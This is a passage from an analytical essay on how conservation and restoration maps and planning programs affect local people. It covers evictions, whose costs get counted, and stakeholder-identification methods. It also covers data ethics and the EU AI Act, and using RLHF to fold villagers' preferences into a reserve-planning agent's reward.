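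Both readings could be right, because the same project could help or harm a village depending on who controls the land afterwards. Erbaugh and colleagues expect benefits where communities have the right to manage and use the forest, and they warn that excluding residents could force some of the world's poorest people to move or give up their livelihoods.

### When people lose the use of land

In October 2009 Kenya's forest service gave the Ogiek, a people who have long hunted and gathered honey in the Mau Forest, 30 days to leave. The government said the forest was a reserved water catchment. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights, including their right to their land. Kenya argued that it was protecting the forest, but the court found no evidence that the Ogiek were the main cause of the damage. It pointed to encroachment by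 other groups, government decisions to release forest land for settlement, and badly judged logging concessions.

People can also lose land without losing their homes, as the Gaddi herders did when foresters' enclosures blocked their routes. Vilela, Malky Harb and Mendizábal Vergara (2022) say in *The impact of protected areas on poverty* that the possibility of evictions and lost access has fuelled opposition to protected areas in countries as different as Germany and Thailand.

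Land rights help determine who can refuse a project and who gets paid for accepting one. Many communities hold land by custom, under unwritten rules. *Rethinking entrenched narratives about protected areas and human wellbeing* explains that officials often sideline such arrangements, although schemes that pay people to look after nature need clear rights to decide who is eligible. A family without a deed may therefore be easy to exclude from both the land and the compensation.

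Such communities may benefit little even when they have restored the land themselves. In Brazil's Atlantic forest, Indigenous lands and agrarian-reform settlements gained 95,568 hectares of long-term restoration between 1985 and 2022, according to *Land tenure regimes influenced long-term restoration gains and reversals*. Yet formal, funded projects have often excluded the communities that achieved such gains, and these communities have received little or no money for the work.

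### Whose losses a plan counts

Planners who want to avoid these losses can include them in the cost layer, the map of costs that a prioritisation program is designed to keep low, but they may include only the losses that are easiest to price. In *Opportunity costs*, Adams, Pressey and Naidoo (2010) divided the cost of conserving land into what smallholders, soybean farmers and ranchers would each give up. They showed that one group's losses can be a poor measure of the true cost, and that a plan based on them can unintentionally shift the burden to other groups.

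An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose any one of three sites would protect the same species:

| Site | Smallholders' loss | Soybean farmers' loss | Ranchers' loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 45 |

A program that counts only soybean profits selects site 1, where smallholders lose 50. If it counts only smallholders' losses, or only ranchers', it selects site 2, where soybean farmers lose 40. Site 3 has the lowest total loss, but the program selects it only if the planners count both the smallholders' and the soybean farmers' losses.

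Even the total depends on the value judgement that a unit of money is equally important to everyone. The smallholders' 15 might feed several families for a year, while the soybean farmers' 20 might be a small part of one company's profit.

Changing the data can also change who bears the burden while the overall benefit stays much the same. In *The risks of overstating the climate benefits of ecosystem restoration*, Doelman and Stehfest (2022) objected that Strassburg and colleagues had confused land cover with land use. Much of the land shown as farmland on the map was a mixture of crops and natural vegetation.

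The map's makers denied the confusion, but ran their program again after excluding the natural vegetation in these mixed areas. The carbon benefit fell by 4.6% and the wildlife benefit by 4.0%, which they took as support for their original estimates. But the share of the selected land that was mixed fell by about half, to around 20%. The total area stayed at 430 million hectares, so the program must have replaced more than 80 million hectares of mixed land with land elsewhere. Different farmers would therefore have to give up their land, even though the carbon and wildlife totals changed little.

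The goal of a restoration plan also affects where its priority areas are. *Optimizing restoration* compares several plans for restoring forest in India. The plan for storing carbon concentrated its priority areas in the Western Ghats, the north-east and the northern Eastern Ghats, while the plan designed to benefit people spread them more evenly.

### Comparing households near reserves with similar households elsewhere

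A restriction on land use doesn't always leave people poorer. *Do Protected Areas Matter?* lists compensation, jobs as rangers or guides, and a share of tourist revenue among the ways local people can gain.

To find out whether they gained, researchers have to estimate how the same people would have lived without the reserve. Governments often put parks on steep, remote land, where farming pays badly anyway, so comparing nearby households with the national average can be misleading. Suppose households near a mountain park earn 80 a year, while households on similar land with no park nearby earn 75. The park's estimated effect is a gain of 5, but comparison with a national average of 100 would suggest a loss of 20.

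*Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* shows how researchers choose households for such a comparison. They matched households inside and outside protected areas by:

- elevation, slope, temperature and rainfall;
- how suitable the land was for farming;
- access to cities and the size of the population;
- ethnic and language group.

They could then compare how many months of the year each household had enough food, how varied its diet was and how well off it was materially. They used the same approach for land and estimated that strict protected areas had reduced forest loss by 25%, though plausible effects ranged from almost nothing to about twice that.

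Matching can't correct for differences that nobody measured. A well-connected village might have persuaded the government to put a park somewhere else, and the same connections might have made it prosperous. Comparing that village with those near the park would make the park look more harmful than it was. The comparison can also go wrong if people who lost land to the park moved into the comparison villages and competed for work there, because the park would then have made those villages poorer too.

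Some of the evidence for gains comes from Costa Rica. *Through what mechanisms do protected areas affect environmental and social outcomes?* describes Ferraro and Hanauer's attempt to explain how protected areas there had reduced poverty. They attributed about two-thirds of the reduction to tourism and the rest to things they had not measured. They detected no effect from changes in forest cover or from new roads, schools and clinics. Their measure of tourism was crude, so they couldn't tell which part of tourism had helped.

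If tourism was the main reason for Costa Rica's gains, a reserve with few visitors may not produce them. Tourist income in the Brazilian Amazon is generally low, according to *Socio-economic and environmental trade-offs in Amazonian protected areas and Indigenous territories*. Strict reserves there also limit local people's access to natural resources, while Indigenous territories and reserves that allow sustainable use support it. The Costa Rican result is therefore weak evidence about a strict reserve deep in the Amazon.

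### How an average gain can hide losers

Even a reliable average doesn't tell us how many people lost. Brockington and Wilkie (2015), in *Protected areas and poverty*, write that protected areas "distribute fortune and misfortune unevenly". Suppose 100 households live near a new reserve. Twenty of them gain 50 each from tourism, 40 lose 10 each because they can no longer graze animals there, and 40 notice no difference. The average change is

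(20 × 50 − 40 × 10) / 100 = 6

A study would correctly report an average gain, although twice as many households lost as gained. The 20 households that gained may also have been the richest to begin with, since owning a spare room or speaking a tourist's language makes it easier to earn money from tourism.

The people who lost most may not be in the survey at all. Suppose the government evicted another ten households when it created the reserve, and each lost 100. They now live somewhere else, so researchers who visit the reserve's neighbours won't meet them. Including them changes the average to

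(20 × 50 − 40 × 10 − 10 × 100) / 110 ≈ −3.6

To avoid this error, researchers would need to get a list of the people who lived there before the reserve and trace those who left. They should also report the results separately for herders, farmers and business owners.

The same problem arises on a larger scale, because the losses from conservation are often local while many of its benefits are global. A forest that absorbs carbon slows warming for everybody, but only the people who used the land lose their grazing. Suppose a reserve is worth 1 to each of a million people and costs 100 nearby families 2,000 each. The total benefit is 1,000,000 and the total loss is 200,000, so the reserve seems well worth having. But unless the families are compensated, each loses 2,000 in return for a benefit of 1. A payment of 0.20 from each of the million people would cover the families' losses in full.

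A small group with a lot to lose usually has good reason to organise. The owners of the Louisiana frog ponds took their case to the Supreme Court and eventually kept their land free of the designation. Poorer farmers may have just as much to lose, but as Fleischman and colleagues point out, they often can't go to court, so they may have far less chance of stopping a plan.

### When local people should have a say

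Payment can at best make up for a decision already made. Fleischman and colleagues want local people involved before anyone sets the goals, and are sceptical of promises to protect those people later. REDD+, an international programme to reduce emissions from deforestation, included social safeguards, but these did not prevent human-rights abuses or the dispossession of Indigenous people.

They also object that Strassburg and colleagues, in their global map, compared farmland with a reference state of old-growth ecosystems and "pre-settlement conditions", which implies that restoration involves removing people. Under a different reference state, farmers might stay where they are and restore some of the wildlife by adding trees to their fields.

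In their reply, quoted by Mongabay, Strassburg and colleagues said well-planned restoration can create jobs, generate income and "strengthen community bonds". Forrest Fleischman agreed that local people might have the most to gain, but said they might also have the most to lose.

Both sides want local people to take part, and disagree mainly about when. Drawing the map first has a practical advantage, because nobody can consult hundreds of millions of people beforehand. Marion Pfeifer, an ecologist at Newcastle University who worked with Fleischman on the critique, doubts that the map is needed. She would start with any landscape where restoration could help, and ask the people who live there what they want. Her approach would make it harder to impose a plan on them, but could overlook a species that no community has a reason to save.

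Some of the dispute is about which result to put on the main map. Doelman and Stehfest calculated that the most prominent version would require restoring about half of all farmland in south-east Asia, Central Africa, the Caribbean and Central America. They thought the version limiting each country to 15% was more realistic and that the paper should have given it more prominence.

The makers replied that 40% of their results section, and 30 of the 52 scenarios in the main text, dealt with feasibility and where the priorities fell. That is a fair answer to the charge that they ignored the problem. But an official or investor in a hurry may look only at the main map, so choosing that map was also a value judgement.

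### Linking a loss to a particular map

The Ogiek case shows that governments have taken people's land in the name of conservation. It is much harder to show that a particular priority map or AI system caused someone to lose land. Schultz and colleagues calculated where the burden would fall if the world followed one map exactly, and say that the countries at the top of their list could never give up so much farmland. Their figures, like the counts of people living on priority land, describe what could happen. The prediction that importers will drop coffee farmers because of a forest map has not been tested yet either.

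*Fifteen essential science advances needed for effective restoration* says that many restoration schemes begin by mapping opportunities without examining how people use, govern or dispute the land. Fleischman, who has studied Indian forest policy for 15 years, told Mongabay that every call to plant more trees is followed by a new government plan, often for land that Indigenous people also claim. Matthew Fagan, an ecologist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, said that the word "priority" conveys urgency and that people will act on it.

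But a government may use a map that didn't change its decision. Fleischman also said that politicians use science to justify "what politicians wanted to do in the first place". In that case, the villagers would have lost their land anyway, and the map would only have made the decision easier to defend. To show that the map made a difference, researchers would need evidence that officials or funders would have chosen other land without it.

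The global restoration map sorts land into bands such as the top 5%, 10% and 15%, which would allow a fairly good test of its effect on households. Squares just inside the top 15% should have similar wildlife, carbon and farm profits to squares just outside it. If a funder used that line to choose projects, researchers could compare households on each side before and after the map came out. If families just inside the line lost more fields than those just outside, the map would be the likely reason, since general enthusiasm for planting trees should affect both groups equally.

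## How to find the people whom an objective affects

Comparing households on either side of a priority line can show who has lost fields, but only after the loss. Anyone who builds or commissions a land map would do better to identify those households beforehand. Developers and researchers already go through several routine checks meant to protect people, but a land map can pass all of them without anyone having considered the farmers it could affect.

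### Checks that look for people in the data

When machine-learning researchers release a dataset, they often publish a datasheet with it, which answers standard questions about how they made the data and what it is for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet. One of its questions is "Does the dataset relate to people?" Researchers who answer no may skip the rest of that section.

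The question comes up twice. In the part about the data's contents, makers who answer "no" can skip the questions about whether the data single out particular groups or individuals, or reveal anything sensitive. In the part about collection, they can skip the questions about whether they told the people concerned, obtained their consent, let them withdraw it later, and analysed how the dataset might affect them. Microsoft's datasheet template includes the same question and also lets makers who answer "no" skip the questions that follow.

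The French national mapping agency, IGN, filled in such a form for *FLAIR* (2023), a dataset for training land-cover models. It contains 77,762 aerial images of France with pixels 20 centimetres across, and experts assigned the land in them to 19 classes. The form asked about people twice. The agency first replied that pedestrians might appear but that nobody could recognise them from above, and the second time it answered no. The agency also reported no ethical review, no analysis of the dataset's potential impact, and no tasks for which people should not use it.

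These answers are reasonable if only the people in the pictures matter. But the agency's "brushwood" class, which it groups with natural vegetation, includes mountain moors and abandoned farmland. A shepherd may graze sheep on the moor, and the owner of the "abandoned" field may only be resting it. The "deciduous" class, also grouped with natural vegetation, includes chestnut trees over 5 metres tall, so it would probably include a chestnut orchard. A model trained on these labels could misclassify a French farm as natural vegetation, much as forest maps misclassify shaded coffee as forest.

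Gebru and colleagues hoped that datasheets would be useful to communities that a model trained on the data might affect. The 2021 version of "Datasheets for Datasets" advises dataset makers to interpret "relate to people" broadly, and it includes a required question about uses that could treat groups unfairly or cause financial harm. IGN answered a shortened form of that question by noting that its dataset covers no tropical or desert areas and depends on images that cloud can block. For a land dataset, it would be more useful to ask whether a decision based on the labels could change what someone may do with a piece of land.

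University ethics boards also look for people in the data. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducts research. The researcher must also have dealt with that person or used private information that identifies them. A researcher who wants to interview ten coffee growers will therefore usually have to contact a board, but one who maps the farms of ten million growers will not, because a satellite image of a hillside is information about the hillside.

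Even if the map went to a board, under the same federal rules the board should not consider, when weighing a study's risks, the long-range effects of applying its findings, such as effects on public policy. The main danger is an effect of this kind, as when a farmer loses a buyer because of a regulation that relies on a map.

Stanford University tried to fill the gap with a second panel, which considers the likely effects of AI research on society before the research is funded. In their paper *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) reported that 58% of the researchers who went through the panel's review felt it had influenced the design of their project. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure whether the researchers had thought of the right people.

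### Where the EU's AI Act stops

A better question is whom a system affects when someone uses it. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires some users of high-risk AI systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start. They must identify the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected by its use", describe the risks to each, and say what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services. Coffee growers would clearly be one of the groups that a forest map is likely to affect.

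But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists eight areas in which a system can count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list does not mention mapping forests, classifying habitats or choosing land to protect, although Article 1, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names environmental protection among the Act's aims. The safety components of some products can also count as high-risk, but a land map is seldom one.

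A map can still come under the Act because of how it is later used. Suppose a French bank uses an AI system to judge farmers' credit risk, and the system takes a forest map into account. Judging people's credit is on the list, so the bank would have to do the assessment. An importer who rejected a grower's coffee after looking at the same map would not have to, though the grower might lose more from the importer's decision than from the bank's.

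The duties for the listed uses have not started either. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission can amend Annex III, as Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* notes, but it can add new uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding land decisions as a ninth area would require new legislation. Even that might not cover the Commission's own forest map, which may not count as an AI system because its makers combined existing datasets using rules they wrote by hand.

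Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mission Critical* that property law often keeps strangers out of a farmer's field but does not clearly cover satellite images of it. They add that residents have no obvious way to accept or refuse these images or the models that other people build from them.

An opt-out would help a community that wants to keep a sacred grove's location secret, or a family that doesn't want strangers to know what it grows. It would do little for the coffee grower, because an importer who found the plot blank on the map might well assume the worst. The grower needs a correct label and a way to challenge a wrong one.

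### Who counts as affected

Several traditions offer a test for who should be on the list, and the tests give different results for the coffee plot. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, trace the word "stakeholder" to Edward Freeman, who introduced it to business theory in 1984. The wide definition of a firm's stakeholders covers those who can affect its purposes or be affected by them. The narrow definition covers only those without whose support the firm would not exist. The grower is a stakeholder in the forest map only by the wide definition, because the Commission could make its map without any grower's support.

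Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. The importer who checks the map is a direct stakeholder, and the grower is an indirect one. The distinction helps developers look beyond users, but it doesn't establish how far they should look. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is now a stakeholder in AI systems that are open to the public.

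They define "secondary stakeholders" as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with them. This fits the striking Hollywood writers and Reddit moderators they mention, who can put pressure on companies, but it would leave out a grower who has never had any influence on the map.

Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, proposed that managers pay more attention to a group the more of three attributes it seems to have: power over the firm, a legitimate claim on it, and urgency, which means that the claim matters a great deal to the group and can't wait. They called groups with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power "dependent", because these groups need someone powerful to take up their cause.

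The grower who can't sell this year's harvest is in this position. Used as a rule for deciding whom to consult, the theory would put growers behind importers simply because growers lack power. It is more useful as a warning. If managers tend to overlook people with legitimate and urgent claims but no power, a search for the people affected should begin with them.

In democratic theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, showed that this includes far more people than the principle's supporters had supposed. Who is affected depends on what is decided, and what is decided depends on who takes part, so nobody can use the outcome to choose the participants. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone who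 might be affected by any option that might come up, which for most decisions means nearly everybody in the world.

A definition of forest can affect more people than those who work the land being classified. If a ministry is considering whether to count shaded coffee as forest, coffee growers have an interest because they may lose a sale if their land is labelled forest. People who gather food in a natural wood also have an interest, because if shaded coffee counts, a company could thin out the wood, plant coffee in it and report no loss of forest. Rubber growers have an interest if the ministry might consider rubber next. And since forests store carbon, the decision has some small effect on everyone alive and on people not yet born.

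Goodin was writing about who should have a vote. He accepted the conclusion as an ideal but looked for more practical alternatives, such as making countries answer for the harm they do to outsiders. A developer deciding whom to look for can draw up a long list without giving everyone on it a vote, and can start with those who might lose most. A rival principle would include only the people whom a law binds. The list would be much shorter, but it would leave out the Mexican grower, because the EU's deforestation regulation binds the importer.

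Some people should be listed as rights-holders rather than just as stakeholders, because an agency can consult stakeholders and then overrule them, whereas a rights-holder may be entitled to refuse. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, says that governments should consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means that the community knows what it is agreeing to. The declaration is not binding in itself, and governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether its consent provision gives communities a veto.

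The deforestation regulation lists this kind of consent among the matters of local law that a company must check. An importer may therefore have to find out whether a community agreed to a plantation, but nobody had to ask the community before classifying its land on the forest map. A map is probably not a "project" in the declaration's sense. Rolf and colleagues recommend that people who build satellite models adopt the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Communities can't stop a satellite from imaging their land, so their authority would have to apply to later steps, such as naming the classes, publishing the map and using it to make decisions.

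Applied to the coffee plot, the tests give different results, though some of the entries are debatable:

| Group | Value sensitive design | Power, legitimacy, urgency | All-affected principle | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European importer | Direct stakeholder | All three | Included | No |
| Coffee grower | Indirect stakeholder | Legitimacy and urgency | Included | Perhaps, on Indigenous land |
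| Seasonal coffee picker | Indirect stakeholder | Legitimacy and urgency | Included | No |
| Coffee drinker in Europe | Indirect stakeholder | Legitimacy | Included | No |

Value sensitive design and the all-affected principle put the drinker, who may pay a few cents more for a cup, in the same category as the picker, who may lose a winter's wages. The right to refuse is a much stronger test than the others, but it misses the picker, who has no such right and may be the poorest person listed in the table. A developer therefore needs the broader tests to find people, and a measure of what each could lose to decide whom to approach first.

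### Animals, rivers and forests

The table lists only people, but some philosophers would add the birds in the shade trees. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that any creature able to suffer has interests, and that these should not count for less because the creature belongs to another species. Others would also include living systems. The forester Aldo Leopold proposed in 1949 that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of soil, water, plants and animals. The lawyer Christopher Stone argued in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) that courts already let people speak for companies and infants, and could let guardians speak for forests and rivers.

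In 2017, New Zealand legally recognised the Whanganui River as a living being. Its appointed guardians speak on its behalf and protect its environmental, social, cultural and economic health. *Leveraging traditional ecological knowledge in ecosystem restoration projects utilizing machine learning* (Rakova and Winter, 2020) describes this arrangement and suggests that similar ones could let nature take part alongside the other stakeholders in a restoration project.

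Critics reply that a river has no experiences, so nothing can go well or badly for it. A guardian also has to decide what is good for the river, which means choosing a reference state. One guardian of a lightly wooded savanna might ask for fire and another for trees, and the savanna has no preference that could decide between them. This second objection is weaker for animals, since a vet can tell whether a goat is starving without first deciding what a healthy landscape looks like.

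Counting individual animals could also conflict with counting species. Silvestro and colleagues rewarded their CAPTAIN program according to how many species survived, so the deaths of a thousand common birds didn't lower its reward as long as others of their species remained. Someone who follows Singer would count each bird, as well as the Gaddi herders' sheep and goats, which can't eat many of the trees that foresters have planted on their pasture, but a follower of Leopold might accept fewer goats for the sake of the hillside.

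Whether animals and ecosystems count in their own right is a value judgement. It seems sensible to list them separately among the affected parties and to name the person who speaks for each. Unlike most AI systems, conservation programs already include wildlife in the objective, often because ecologists wrote it. If the same ecologists also speak for the wildlife when the agency consults people, their view shapes both the objective and the consultation, and the agency may never hear from the picker.

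### A procedure, tried on a coffee plot

No single source sets out a complete method for finding the people whom a map affects. The following procedure is a synthesis of steps from several:

1. List the decisions that will use the output. The assessment under Article 27 begins in this way, with a description of the processes in which the organisation will use the system.
2. For each class and each error, write down who could gain or lose land, income or access. This extends Douglas's argument that scientists should consider the foreseeable harm from their errors, and borrows from Adams, Pressey and Naidoo the practice of recording each group's losses separately.
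3. Look for people who use the land without a title to it, or for only part of the year. Rakova and Winter argue that satellite and drone images can't show what a place means to people, and suggest surveys by ethnographers, who study how communities live.
4. Ask everyone found so far whom they would add. Social scientists call this snowball sampling.
5. Stop according to a rule set in advance. Ajmani and colleagues stopped at "saturation", the point at which interviewers judge that further interviews would add little.
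6. Repeat the search when someone puts the output to a new use. Article 27 similarly requires organisations to update an assessment that has gone out of date.

For the shaded coffee plot in Mexico, the first step identifies at least four decisions: an importer decides whether to buy, an inspector whether to hold up a shipment, a roaster whether to buy from large estates instead of small farms, and a lender whether the farm can repay a loan.

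In the second step, the map has two classes and each can be right or wrong, which gives four cases:

| Map shows | What was there in 2020 | Who could lose | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Shaded coffee | The grower, pickers and local traders | Large estates and farms in full sun |
| Not forest | Forest, cleared since | People who gathered food or fuel there | Whoever cleared it |
| Forest | Forest, cleared since | Whoever cleared it and anyone they employ | People who use the remaining forest |
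| Not forest | Shaded coffee | Hardly anyone | The grower |

The third row is easy to forget because the map is right. A plantation company may have cleared the forest, or a family that needed somewhere to grow food. The law is meant to make both lose their European buyers, but anyone listing the people the map affects would still have to include the family.

The second step is to think about who might be affected, and the third is to visit. The title to the plot may be in a husband's name although his wife runs the farm. The pickers may be migrants who come for the harvest, roughly from November to March, so a surveyor who visited in August would not meet them. Neighbours may collect firewood when the grower prunes the shade trees, or keep beehives under the trees. Rakova and Winter describe gardens on the lower slopes of Mount Kilimanjaro where the Chagga people grow crops and keep livestock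 among trees, with over 500 species in a single garden. From above, such a garden could easily be mistaken for wild forest, although several people may depend on different parts of it.

In the fourth step, the pickers may mention the driver who brings them and the woman who cooks for them. The manager of the growers' cooperative will probably mention its members but may forget growers outside it who sell to a passing trader. People tend to name others they know, so the search should begin in several unconnected places, such as the cooperative, the trader's warehouse and a village clinic.

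Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, which could help with the stopping rule. Two teams search separately. If the first finds n₁ groups of affected people, the second finds n₂, and m groups appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose the first team starts at the cooperative and finds 12 groups, the second starts at the clinic and finds 10, and 8 groups are on both lists. The estimated total is 15. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 8, or 14, so they have probably missed about one. If only 4 groups were on both lists, the teams would have found 18 of an estimated 30 and should keep looking.

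The formula assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams go in August, both will miss the pickers, and the estimate will be too low. It might be reasonable to stop searching when the estimate is at most one missing group and when searches from two new starting points, one of them made during the harvest, have found nobody who could lose land, access or a tenth of a year's income. The choice of a tenth is a value judgement, so whoever makes it should publish it.

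The sixth step matters because a new use can reverse the effects of an error. Suppose the Mexican government later used the same map to decide where to pay for tree planting. If the map showed a shaded coffee plot as forest, the error would no longer lose the grower a sale, but it might make the grower ineligible for a payment. An open woodland that the map had missed might now attract planters. The people who graze animals there would then have to be on the second list, although they had no reason to be on the first.

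### How well such searches work

The best evidence for asking people who else should be included comes from software engineering. Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010), in *StakeNet*, studied a computer system with 30,000 users. They asked the people involved to recommend others with a stake in it, and built a network from the answers. Using data from 68 people, they found that the method identified most of the stakeholders. It also uncovered an important role that the original project team had overlooked, which harmed the project. But everyone in the study belonged to an organisation or dealt with one, so they were much easier to find than a migrant picker would be.

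Ajmani and colleagues, for example, interviewed 12 people with an indirect relationship to AI: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They recruited them through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and forums for moderators. They judged that they had reached saturation, the point at which more interviews would add little new. That may well be right for people of this kind, but it doesn't show that they had heard from everyone with an indirect stake in AI, because people outside those groups, lists and forums had no chance of taking part.

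Language models can produce a list of affected groups in seconds. *AHA!* (Buçinca et al., 2023) asked crowd workers and a language model how five planned uses of AI could harm particular stakeholders. Together they gave 4,113 possible harms, a more varied set than either gave alone. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni et al., 2024) tested a tool in which a language model suggests uses, stakeholders and harms to people designing AI applications. After using it, the 42 participants were better at identifying harms on their own.

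The models of 2026 are much stronger than those used in both studies, and would probably suggest more and better groups. Neither study compared the suggestions with the people who turned out to be harmed, so the studies show that the tools help developers think of possibilities, but not that they find everyone harmed. A model might suggest that beekeepers use coffee farms, but somebody still has to find out whether any keep hives in this valley. The suggestions are most useful before the visit, as a list of people to ask about.

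Researchers could test ways of identifying affected people on cases where the losers are already known, such as the herders at the Charanka solar park. They would give a language model, a panel of experts and a team of local interviewers only the information available before the project began. They could then count how many of the groups that later lost something were named by each, and how many of the groups each named lost nothing. Charanka would be too easy for a language model whose training data described it, so the researchers would need cases that nobody has yet written up.

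Since any search will miss someone, people also need a way to come forward. The assessment under Article 27 has to describe how people can complain, which is a sensible requirement for any map that affects land. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the system. A complaints form in English on a European website would be little use to a picker in Chiapas, but staff at the village clinic might be able to pass on a complaint.

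### Makers who can't foresee every use

People who make general-purpose maps can object that the first step is too demanding. IGN released *FLAIR* under an open licence and encourages researchers to use it to train models for other tasks, including detecting objects and changes in the landscape. It can't list every decision that people might base on those models. If the law made IGN responsible for all those decisions, it might stop publishing data that other people use for good purposes. Rolf and colleagues note that the same kind of model can help farmers get crop insurance or, if its predictions are wrong, leave them worse off.

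The makers of a dataset can often foresee how it will be used, even when they don't know who will use it. The European Commission made its forest map to accompany a particular law, so it knew that importers would check farms against the map. A national land-cover dataset will very likely help someone to decide where to build, plant or protect. The objection is right that nobody should expect IGN to visit every shepherd, but when IGN answered the question about tasks for which the data are unsuitable, it could have added one sentence warning that its classes don't show whether anyone is using a moor or a resting field.

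The AI Act offers a possible model for dividing this work between the makers and users of land maps. Under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's legal duties. The original provider must then tell them about the system's known limitations and failures, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Under a similar arrangement for land maps, the makers would publish their definitions and typical errors, and whoever uses a map to make decisions about land would look for the people affected.

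At present this arrangement rarely helps people on mapped land, because the duties pass to the new user only if the new use is high-risk, and the list of high-risk uses doesn't include decisions about land. The map's makers and the importer can each say the other is responsible. Until the law changes, a maker could divide the duties through the map's licence. Anyone who wanted to use the map to refuse a purchase or restrict land use would first have to search for the people affected, and would have to report any errors they found. This would be hard to enforce against thousands of importers, but the makers would learn from the reports which farms their map gets wrong.

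## Putting people's judgements into the objective

Once planners have listed the people a plan affects, they can ask them what they think of it and redraw the boundaries by hand. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (posted November 2025, revised August 2026), Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose putting the answers into the program's objective instead. They would retrain CAPTAIN, an agent that learns to place reserves in a simulated landscape, with RLHF, the method developers use to train chatbots on people's judgements. The proposal has no field results, so nobody yet knows whether it would produce better plans for villagers or wildlife.

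### Adding people to the reward

CAPTAIN would begin as it does now, by making a plan from data on species, threats and costs. A conservation charity or a university would then show the plan to local people, in workshops, citizens' juries or surveys, and collect their reactions. The program would turn these into a second reward, train again and produce a new plan, and the cycle would repeat until the result was satisfactory. The combined reward is

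total reward = R(s, a) + α × R_human(s, a, H)

Here s is the state of the landscape, a is the action, such as protecting a set of sites, and H is the feedback. R is the existing reward for saving species at low cost, and R_human is the reward learned from people. The weight α, which is zero or higher, sets how much people's preferences count relative to the biological targets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is the number of species a plan saves and R_human is the villagers' score for it, from 0 to 10. Plan 1 saves 50 species and scores 2, and plan 2 saves 44 species and scores 5. The total, R + αR_human, is 50 + 2α for plan 1 and 44 + 5α for plan 2, so the program chooses plan 2 when α is above 2. Here α is the number of species the planners would give up to raise the villagers' score by one point.

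α is itself a value judgement, because no fact about frogs or villagers determines it. Its meaning also depends on the units, so even an α of 1 isn't neutral. If the planners had scored the villagers' opinions from 0 to 100, the program would switch to plan 2 at an α of 0.2 instead of 2.

Silvestro and colleagues suggest trying different values of α to see the gains and losses from each, but somebody still has to choose one. Villagers who would lose pasture have a reason to want a high α, while people far away who care about the species have a reason to want a low one. To combine their views, the planners would need another rule, with its own weights.

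### Turning answers into scores

The simplest kind of feedback is a paired choice. People see two plans that CAPTAIN has produced and say which they prefer. The program then fits a score r to each plan so that

chance of choosing plan 1 over plan 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If 73 of 100 people choose plan 1, the scores differ by about 1. If 95 choose it, they differ by about 3.

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, can't distinguish a village where everyone is a little unsure from one where 73 farmers always choose plan 1 and 27 herders always choose plan 2. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual training method treats such disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, when it is actually combining opposed opinions. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every option, they note, the method ranks options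 by how often a random person would prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking is the same as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that tends to favour options most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. Suppose 60 of 100 villagers prefer a hill reserve to a forest reserve. The program then produces a second forest reserve that is almost the same as the first, but everyone likes it slightly less. The hill reserve still beats each forest reserve by 60 to 40, so its average share of the votes is 60%. The first forest reserve gets 40% against the hill reserve and 100% against the second forest reserve, an average of 70%. It therefore moves into first place, even though nobody has changed their mind.

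Halpern and colleagues see this as a particular danger for chatbots, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. It could affect CAPTAIN too, because plans from the same agent may well share most of their sites. Whoever decides which plans to show the villagers therefore has some power over the result, and should at least remove the near-copies.

People could also mark places on a map, such as a hunting ground or a sacred grove. The program would smooth the marks into a continuous surface of rewards and penalties, so that land near a mark also receives some of its score. Smoothing suits a hunting ground with vague edges, but a sacred grove may have an exact boundary that villagers know. Marking a place also reveals its location, but Silvestro and colleagues point out that the models are small enough to run offline, so a community could keep its own data.

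A language model would convert each comment from surveys and meetings into a list of numbers, with similar statements receiving similar numbers, and the program would look for patterns of preference. This could easily lose some of the meaning. For example, a herder who says "we would accept the reserve if we could graze there in the dry season" is making an offer, but the program might record only moderate support and leave out the condition.

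### Whose answers count, and how much

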